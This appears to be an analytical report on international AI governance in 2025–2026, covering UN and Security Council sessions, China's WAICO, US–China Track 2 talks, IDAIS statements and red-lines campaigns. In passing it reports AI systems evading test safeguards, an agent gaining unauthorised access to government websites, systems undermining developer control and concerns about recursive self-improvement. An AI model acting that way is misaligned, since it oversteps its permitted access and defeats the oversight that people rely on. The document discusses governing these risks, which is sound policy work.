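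Governments had also disagreed about human rights. Three legal scholars, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), found no reference to them in the statements by Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights law. The scholars thought wider access to AI was the theme most likely to produce commitments. That fits the written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

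The session produced new initiatives, including a child safety pledge and a network for capacity-building. However, the five civil society coalitions reported few opportunities to engage directly with governments. They asked organisers for help with visas, explicit confirmation of speakers, and at least two weeks' notice of any changes to panels. The last two requests suggest that some participants had travelled to Geneva without knowing whether they would speak.

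PBS's *Watch live day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025) reports that when the UN created the Dialogue and the scientific panel, Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House called them the most globally inclusive approach to governing AI but predicted that they would be "mostly powerless". The first session did not disprove her prediction. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked mainly about adoption and economic growth. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN describes the Dialogue as an annual event, but experts at a Brookings forum noted that its current mandate covers only this one further meeting.

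### Company leaders at the Security Council

Company leaders got a much more exclusive audience at the Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security. France called a meeting on AI for 23 September 2026, during the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists Altman, Amodei, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue and Yoshua Bengio as the four briefers. Bengio also helps to lead a non-profit, LawZero, but he represented the UN's scientific panel, so none of the four spoke for an independent organisation.

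Companies had a smaller share of earlier briefings. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark spoke alongside the UN secretary-general and the Chinese professor Zeng Yi, according to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*. For the 2025 debate, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* listed the secretary-general and two academics, Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford, as briefers.

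The theory that governments grant access in exchange for information explains the 2026 guest list fairly well. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip* reports that a European diplomat told Reuters the main aim was to highlight the practical risks of AI losing control. Altman and Delangue ran the companies on either side of the July breach. While the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government website in June. But METR, which had no product to defend, had investigated the July breach and could have described it too.

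The executives asked for some of what safety groups want. Besides incident reporting, Amodei called for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and stronger verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Governments may find warnings about AI harder to dismiss when they come from the people selling it. The companies also have a commercial interest in how the standards are written, since a standard based on tests they already run would cost them less than one designed by an outsider.

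The independent organisations gained access but did not win over the American government. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, told the Council to share good practice instead of "establishing a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted closer cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies.

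The executives had other chances to meet political leaders that year besides the Council meeting. In June, France had brought leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the G7 heads of government. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held talks in Washington on 24 September and then attended a White House dinner with guests including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whereas an NGO might wait years to speak with either president.

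### China's new organisation

China is building a forum with a different membership, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by November and that China had become the first to approve the agreement.

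Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that the agreement sets no conditions on members' political systems or values and emphasises the gap in access to technology between richer and poorer countries. This should appeal to the many governments that put capacity-building first in the UN's consultation.

However, WAICO's openness applies to states. A Chinese official described membership as open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. It is unclear whether non-governmental bodies will be able to observe or speak at meetings. At the first WAICO summit, in Beijing, Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics, a request that an NGO might well have made at the UN.

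Some independent organisations have taken part in Chinese-hosted work on AI. AI Safety Connect and SaferAI, for example, contributed to the World Internet Conference's report on frontier risks. WAICO might welcome technical groups like these, but it would probably be less open to a rights group that criticises police surveillance in member countries.

### Who is missing?

Many African researchers have argued that the summits and institutes were set up without them. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that only 26.8% of the African states they had data on showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. They proposed creating one for the continent, an annual forum under the African Union, and an early warning system for harm, with tests in more than 25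 African languages.

Their examples show why it matters who designs the tests. OpenAI banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles intended to influence Ghana's presidential election. In Ethiopia, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war. A laboratory that tests a model's safeguards only in English could easily miss similar abuse in other languages.

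The Geneva coalitions thought that women and Indigenous Peoples were also under-represented at the Global Dialogue. Travel is one barrier to taking part. An organisation that wanted to follow the subject in person in 2026 had to pay to send people to New Delhi in February, Geneva in July and New York in September. The UN selected some participants from developing countries for support, but it lists only four contributors to that support: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry.

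Private donors therefore have considerable influence over which organisations can keep attending. The Future of Life Institute supported both hosts of the New Delhi panel and has recommended $3.8 million in grants to IASEAI alone. The institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, one of the panellists, was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Donahoe, the moderator, founded the investment firm Sympathico Ventures, another of AI Safety Connect's sponsors. These two hosts are too small a sample to show how much of the field's money comes from a handful of donors.

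### Does a narrow group speak for humanity?

In March 2026 The Elders, a group of former national leaders and senior officials, joined AI researchers and others in calling for "a more inclusive global dialogue". In their declaration, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (The Elders, 2026), they ask governments to broaden AI safety to cover social, political and economic effects.

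Many of the 16 signatories asking for a wider conversation already take part in it. Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair the UN's scientific panel, Stuart Russell leads IASEAI, and Zeng Yi had briefed the Security Council in 2023. Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake had also signed the statement at Bletchley. Only one signatory, Kenya's technology envoy Philip Thigo, represented an African country or institution.

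Safety groups can reply that they don't need a mandate to warn people. Segun and colleagues agree that frontier models pose risks everywhere, although some places will suffer more than others. If a researcher in California has good evidence that a model could help someone start an epidemic, people in Nairobi have reason to listen whether or not they chose her to represent them. This is a good argument for letting safety groups raise the alarm, but a weaker one for letting them decide the response, because limits on powerful models could also slow the spread of useful technology, and countries that have little of it may weigh that drawback differently.

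Safety groups can also point to the UN's consultation, in which most groups outside government put safety first and more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa. These results suggest that the concern is not limited to a few Western organisations. However, the respondents were self-selected and may have meant different things by "safety". The Geneva coalitions count sexual deepfakes and gendered disinformation as safety failures, so an organisation that ranked safety first was not necessarily thinking about loss of human control.

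Giving every government a seat would not fully solve the problem either. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear their own authorities' use of facial recognition. Those governments are unlikely to raise that concern in Geneva, so it may not be heard there unless someone else can raise it.

Aneja and Gupta want the Global Dialogue to give evidence from affected communities as much standing as evidence from governments and scientists. They also propose permanent regional forums with the money and authority to shape its agenda. Regional forums would cut travel costs for groups that cannot afford to attend distant meetings. But governments would have to give up some control over the agenda, and so far they have been much more willing to let outsiders speak than to let them influence what is discussed.

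## What do unofficial talks between Chinese and Western experts achieve?

Experts choose the subjects of unofficial (Track 2) talks, including how an AI error might start a war, whereas governments set the agenda at summits and the UN. The experts also meet far more often than officials do. The American and Chinese governments held one formal meeting on AI risk, in May 2024, and had not held another when their presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. By then, one unofficial series had held 14 rounds, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues note in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

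### How a Track 2 dialogue works

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run a series of unofficial talks on AI and national security. Several participants explained their methods in a public Brookings discussion, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

The organisers began by finding partners whose governments might listen to them. In July 2019, after a session on AI at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the first round took place that October. Colin Kahl, who had been under secretary of defence in the Biden administration, later led the American team. Tsinghua draws on more than 20 experts, who meet among themselves between rounds and contribute even when they can't attend. Both teams kept most of their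 members from year to year.

Many Track 2 meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in neutral countries and agreed to stay out of public view at first. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, said they published nothing about it for a few years. He thought privacy eased the pressure on participants, and that dinners and side conversations did a lot to build trust before the pandemic forced the group online.

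Each team also wrote memos for the other before the early rounds. Meserole found the memos on how AI systems fail especially useful. If military planners believe that their rival doesn't understand these failures, they will expect it to rush unsafe systems into service and may cut corners to keep up. A memo showing that the rival's experts know the dangers weakens this reason to rush, although the experts who write such memos don't buy the weapons.

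The teams then worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled system caused an accident. She made sure that nobody could tell whether the system was American or Chinese, so participants could discuss how to prevent escalation without having to defend their own country. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides sometimes took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider learned from the differences because each side wrote about the dangers that worried it most.

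Joint papers come later, if at all. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams chose to write a glossary, encouraged by the example of the five recognised nuclear powers, which had published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. In February 2024 the teams discussed their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions their governments had already published rather than looking for a shared one, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. These comparisons matter because a promise of "human control" is worth little if one government means that a person approves every strike and the other means that a person could switch the system off.

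Finally, participants tell officials what they have learned. In some series they do this at the meeting itself, and in others through private briefings afterwards. This step matters most for influence and is the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Why governments tolerate talks they do not control

R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years and previously worked in the American government. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says the talks give governments "total deniability". Experts can look for possible overlap between the two countries' policies, and officials can then adopt an idea or ignore it. If a minister suggested the same idea, the other government would treat it as an offer.

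Edelman's other reason is that officials do not have time to spend 100 hours in a dialogue or write a 50-page study of every question, so they rely on outsiders to do it. On the Chinese side, CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, similarly said that academics should do the preparatory work while governments are not ready to talk. The unofficial talks also cost governments little. The Brookings series, for example, has been paid for by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which was founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest.

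Governments have some control even over unofficial talks, because they issue the visas and can cause problems for people who attend. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wants them to be able to take part without worrying that it will make future travel harder.

Edelman is modest about what the dialogue can do. He says it rests on mutual interest, because the two governments do not trust each other, and that the wider relationship keeps affecting it. Xiao has found that new sanctions make the next round harder. Ryan Hass, another American participant, describes progress as "jagged", since some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others achieve a lot. But Edelman thinks the two countries share a fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for cyberattacks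 or biological weapons. He was also struck to hear from Beijing that the technology is moving too fast for the Chinese government to keep up, a complaint he had heard in Washington for 15 or 20 years.

By spring 2024 the teams had agreed on three broad points. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, people should have appropriate oversight or control of them, and people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side conceded much on the first point, since the law already applies to every weapon. The second is open to wide interpretation because of the word "appropriate". The third is more definite, and the two presidents endorsed it that November.

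### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists lead the other major series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, started it in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings with various partners, among them the Berggruen Institute. Unlike the Brookings group, the scientists publish a statement after every meeting. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* covers the first four:

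- Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023: on the eve of the Bletchley summit, the signatories called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, in quite general terms.
- Beijing, March 2024: they proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.
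- Venice, September 2024: they asked for institutions to support those red lines, including emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers and research into verification.
- Shanghai, July 2025: they argued that some systems already try to undermine their developers' control. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that others can verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems that are safe by design.

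The Venice proposals included some means of enforcement. According to the text in Noema, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines, and states could make market access depend on compliance with global standards.

The Royal Society in London and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the event, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement. The scientists predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay release, and to write these into a "legal compact"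 instead of relying on voluntary promises. They also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to new models, so that defenders could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. They called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and suggested that developers of open-weight models remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data, because nobody can recall these models after release.

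The scientists' requests have become more practical and, in one sense, less ambitious. In Beijing they wanted to prohibit whole categories of AI system, which would have restricted the leading laboratories in both countries. In London they concentrated on criminals and terrorists, whom both governments already want to stop, and mentioned loss of control mainly as a future danger. The London advice is probably easier to accept, but a government could follow most of it without limiting how capable its own companies' models become.

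The signatories include some people who influence AI development. The chief executive of China's Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and Anthropic's Sam Bowman signed in Venice and Shanghai. The director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute signed twice. Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

The scientists have also had good access to Chinese officials. They presented the red lines to senior officials in Beijing, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. During the Shanghai meeting, the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton and other visiting experts. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development. This official account gave prominence to the city's plans for AI, although Hinton had come to warn about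 it.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, states that Track 2 statements such as those from Ditchley and Beijing "have informed" later official negotiations. The timing is consistent with this, since both statements came before the first official US–China talks on AI, but those talks went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. The Beijing statement had therefore not persuaded the delegation, even if it had informed them.

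### Concordia AI

Foreign scientists need a Chinese partner who knows the local laboratories and can explain what worries officials. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise headed by its founder, Brian Tse, does some of this work. Unlike CISS, it focuses more on the safety of frontier models than on military security. It has run forums on frontier AI safety at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, where both Chinese developers and foreign researchers speak.

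Tse signed the 2025 IDAIS statement and sat on the steering committee for the follow-up to the Singapore Consensus, for which researchers met in May 2026. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists him alongside Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark and the heads of several Chinese institutes. Chris Meserole, by then head of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, was also on the committee. This overlap means that people and ideas can move easily between these series of talks.

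Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, may be as useful as its meetings, because few Western officials read Chinese policy debates in the original. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarised what scholars in China wanted from the official talks that the two presidents agreed to in May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but said China would not be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. An American negotiator could learn from this that a proposal for joint testing needs Chinese co-authors. However, Concordia favours cooperation, so readers who rely on it may hear less from Chinese experts who don't.

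### Did Track 2 lead to the 2024 nuclear statement?

The best candidate for a success of unofficial (Track 2) talks is the joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, which affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, later called it the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*).

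The statement is narrower than some press reports suggested. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. It includes no way for either country to check the other's compliance. Sullivan said at the time that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and presented the agreement as a foundation for later work.

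The case for Track 2 rests on timing and on the participants' own accounts. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the principle, and Hass and Kahl had published it, more than six months before the presidents endorsed it in Lima. Kahl later said he was "proud" of the endorsement. Forrest, who funded the dialogue, went further and traced the progress back to the glossary.

But the American government already had the idea. Sullivan had announced in 2023 that the White House would seek a global accord to keep a human in the loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), experts said that nuclear command could be a key point of agreement, and one former official expected any deal with China to be "low-hanging fruit". Track 2 talks could therefore have made a difference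 only by changing China's position.

That position does seem to have changed. China resisted nuclear talks for months before Lima (Nover, 2024, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a document from Seoul with a similar rule, and asked how Beijing had come to agree. Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak to China's decision-making (White House, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*). Kahl did not identify any Chinese official who remembered a briefing from the Tsinghua team, or any memo that cited the dialogue.

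Concordia's newsletter instead attributes the agreement to the official talks in May 2024, even though they had gone badly. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, also places it after those talks in his history of cooperation between the two countries. He calls Track 2 a "supplementary channel" and does not credit it with the agreement, although his centre co-hosts the dialogue.

The dialogue probably helped a little to bring about the Lima statement, though the statement could easily have happened without it. By publishing the principle, the teams showed each government that well-connected experts on the other side could accept it, which made it safer to propose.

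### The Pugwash precedent

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wrote that cooperation between scientists and governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the Cold War. The main example of such cooperation is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from East and West first met in 1957. Like the AI dialogues, they brought together experts who took part as individuals but often had contacts in government. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

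Supporters of unofficial talks make their strongest claims about missile defence. In the 1960s some American experts concluded that defences against nuclear missiles would be dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. Americans made this argument to Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in 1964. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it when President Lyndon Johnson's government put it to him in 1967. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

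Emanuel Adler argued in *International Organization* in 1992 that American experts developed the theory of arms control, took it into their own government, and then passed it to Soviet colleagues through Pugwash and other contacts. Matthew Evangelista studied the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using archives and interviews, and found that Soviet scientists who met Americans at such gatherings carried the arguments home to people in power. He theorised that this could work in a dictatorship because the few people who made Soviet policy, though hard for outsiders to reach, could act on advice without having to win over a legislature.

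There are other explanations for the treaty. The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and could not have stopped a large attack. The United States had also begun to build defences of its own, and Soviet leaders had good reason to fear losing that race. Any of these might have been enough to lead to the treaty. Both countries also went on adding nuclear warheads after 1972, so even if the scientists did help bring the treaty about, it did not end the arms race.

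Pugwash is still better evidence for Track 2 than anything in the AI record, because Evangelista could trace an argument from a meeting to a government. That became possible only decades later, when Soviet archives had opened and participants were willing to talk. Historians may eventually find the same kind of evidence about Lima. The difference in speed is more worrying, because the argument about missile defence took eight years to get from a Pugwash meeting to a treaty, and AI systems change a great deal in a single year.

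### Did the talks prepare the ground for 2026?

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks, and that American officials announced plans for a line to report AI incidents before the two leaders' September summit. American officials attributed the May agreement to alarm in both capitals about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In the winter of 2024–25, Sullivan had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest, but he said this had "all changed" within weeks of the model's debut.

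Participants in Track 2 talks have made modest claims about their influence. When Hass and Edelman discussed the new official dialogue in July, neither said that their own unofficial dialogue had brought it about. Xiao wrote in September that experts in IDAIS and various Track 2 groups were already discussing many of the technical issues, and that the main obstacles were political. She also proposed emergency contact points between government agencies, which resemble the planned incident line. But American officials had been discussing such a channel since May, and Xi had reportedly favoured one in 2023.

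These accounts suggest that officials who want to negotiate will find some of the technical work already done, but they do not show that the unofficial talks led to the 2026 arrangements. Hass blamed the failure of the 2024 talks on poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two delegations with different expectations of the agenda. Track 2 participants had spent years learning what the other side wanted to discuss, so the officials either did not ask them or did not use their answers well. Sullivan has written that there is "no substitute" for governments talking directly (Sullivan).

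### Are the Chinese participants independent?

A Chinese scholar who depends on the state for a job and permission to travel may have little freedom to depart from official policy. CISS does research for Chinese ministries, and some IDAIS signatories work for a government-affiliated institute. An American who hears them agree to something can't be sure whether they believe it or have permission to say it.

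Supporters of the talks can reply that these ties are useful. A scholar with no contacts in the government could speak freely but would have nobody to report to, and the Soviet scientists Evangelista describes mattered because they could reach the leadership. The American team also has ties to its government, since Kahl, Edelman and Hass all served in it, though they risk much less by criticising it.

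Some evidence also suggests that the Chinese participants think for themselves. At the 2025 Brookings event, Lu Chuanying said he did not believe current methods would lead to AGI, and Xiao then told the audience that Chinese experts fiercely disagree about this. The objection is more convincing on military questions. Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI but the Americans were still waiting to see China's, so they had little to check their counterparts' statements against.

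Others criticise the choice of experts. China-US Focus points out that most participants in recent Track 2 talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few scientists or people from industry. Such a group could neglect technical safety questions. IDAIS does include scientists, but they have less experience negotiating with a rival state.

### Do the talks give away an advantage?

Each side suspects the other's motives. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". Some people at Anthropic, which has championed diplomacy with China, worry that Beijing could use negotiations to constrain American companies while they are ahead. Critics in Washington point to earlier agreements with China on trade and cybersecurity, which they now think put American firms at a disadvantage.

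Those were official agreements. Track 2 participants cannot make concessions on anyone's behalf, but they could still reveal useful information. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams limited this risk by working from published definitions and invented crises. The risk is probably greater when scientists from rival laboratories discuss how to test for dangerous abilities, because a detailed test of a model's hacking skill could also help a developer improve that skill.

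Talks can also provide information. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing, said that official dialogue gives the United States "visibility" into where China is going with AI and what has failed (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument applies to unofficial talks too, but she also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities in order to exploit them. Chinese participants who expected this would have good reason to say less about how their systems fail, which is the information Meserole found most valuable.

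## Do open letters and joint statements change what governments say?

Open letters leave a better record than Track 2 talks do. The organisers publish the wording, the date and the signatories' names, so anyone can compare the text with what governments say later.

In September 2025, campaigners asked governments to agree on red lines for AI. A year later, 22 political leaders signed a statement about frontier AI, and campaigners responded to it within three days.

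In 2023 Elon Musk co-signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei backed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence. The effect of the red lines campaign is easier to test than the effect of these appeals because the campaign gave governments a deadline.

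### The red lines call

Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting marking the organisation's 80th anniversary, according to the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA, 2025). CeSIA manages the campaign with The Future Society, another non-profit, and Mark Nitzberg of IASEAI is also an organiser. The call's signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026 (CeSIA and The Future Society, 2025).

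More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed within two days, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* (2025). More than 300 prominent people, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners, and over 90 organisations have now signed. The 11 heads of state and ministers on the list have all left office, including Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, so they can sign without committing a government.

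Some signatories worked for the companies that the red lines would restrict, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Altman and Amodei did not sign, although both had backed the 2023 statement. The scientists Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi signed from China, as did the AI developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.

The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, and its organisers leave the final choice to scientists and diplomats. Some of the examples they offer concern what people do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using it for social scoring. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without permission or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

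This openness must have helped to attract signatures, because a privacy campaigner and a scientist worried about loss of control could support the same text. It also postponed the hardest part, which is defining the limits precisely. One example would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. States would have to agree on how to measure both speeds before they could tell whether a developer had broken the rule.

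The organisers' detailed plan was more modest than their headline demand. They hoped that the UN's scientific panel would write about verifiable red lines, that governments would endorse some at the New Delhi summit, and that the Global Dialogue in Geneva would produce a fuller list. By the end of 2026, they wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states launching them. Even if everything had gone to plan, governments would probably have only begun treaty talks by the end of the year.

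### The leaders' call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their statement at the UN on 21 September 2026. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes AI systems that have evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders then make three demands:

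1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

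The statement has no legal force. It creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It uses the word "mandatory" in a request to companies, but the leaders did not promise to pass laws making testing compulsory.

News reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because some counted leaders and others counted states. On the first day, 22 leaders signed, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who is not a national leader. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. Two days later campaigners referred to more than 27 heads of state and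 government.

The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Most of the countries involved use AI rather than host its leading developers, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting. The leaders were therefore making demands of companies mostly outside their jurisdiction, although the European Commission can regulate what those companies sell in the EU.

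The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative the same day and repeated its wording about an institution almost exactly, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). An NGO might spend years trying to get a phrase into a UN statement, as the two leaders did within hours.

### The campaigners' answer

On 24 September the two organisers of the red lines campaign, CeSIA and The Future Society, published a further statement with AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They welcomed the leaders' call and asked governments to go further. Their main demand was to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely.

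The campaigners argued that governments need time to deal with the risks of AI, and that self-improving systems would leave them less time. At present, each company sets its own limit on self-improvement and judges whether it has kept to it. The campaigners wanted governments to turn these limits into one common threshold, with independent verification.

They also asked for clear legal liability and an independent authority with the power to enforce the rules. Developers would have to show this authority that their most capable systems, including those they used only internally, were safe. Auditors would decide what to examine and publish their findings independently. Companies would report serious incidents publicly, and governments would prepare an international response, including ways to shut systems down.

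The day after publication, AI Safety Connect held a conference alongside the General Assembly, where Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, explained the concern about self-improvement. She said that as AI does more of the work of building its successors, it becomes much harder for people to make sure the new system has the goal they intended (El Cronista, *UN*).

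By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, among them IASEAI, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI. Far fewer signed than had signed the red lines call, though the organisers had only a few days to collect names. The groups running the two campaigns also overlap, so officials who received both texts were hearing largely from the same people. AI Safety Connect's founders, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, had earlier co-founded The Future Society, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

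### What governments adopted, softened and left out

| Subject | Red lines call, September 2025 | Leaders' call, 21 September 2026 | Self-improvement statement, 24 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | An international agreement on red lines | None | Limit recursive self-improvement until it is safe |
| Thresholds | Shared by all advanced developers | States meet when models cross them | A common one, with independent verification |
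| Testing | Organisers suggest mandatory safety audits | Companies test before deployment and admit evaluators | Auditors choose the scope and publish independently |
| Incidents | Not in the text | Governments share reports of serious ones | Companies report publicly; governments prepare shutdown mechanisms |
| International body | Organisers suggest one like the nuclear inspectorate | UN members "explore creating" one | Open negotiations on one now |
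| Enforcement | "Robust enforcement mechanisms" | None | Liability and an authority with legal powers |
| Access for poorer countries | Not in the text | Expertise, scientific capacity and trusted evaluation | Not in the text |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | None | No date, but "now" |

The leaders adopted many of the measures the campaigners had proposed, including independent evaluation, shared standards and verification, but left out the prohibitions those measures were supposed to enforce. A red line would require a developer to stop if its model crossed it, whereas the leaders' third demand would have governments meet to discuss the matter. Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, published a news-agency summary that wrongly described the institution as summoning states that cross the limits, which would be a much stronger power.

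The call for a new institution is also weaker than it first appears, because UN members could satisfy it by commissioning a study and deciding that existing bodies were enough. The campaigners seem to have noticed this, because three days later they asked governments to open negotiations instead.

The leaders did add a promise of expertise and evaluation for countries in every region, which neither civil society text contains. That promise may have helped to bring in Kenya and South Africa, since many governments put capacity-building first in the UN's consultation. A coalition of only rich countries would have found it harder to present its proposal as global.

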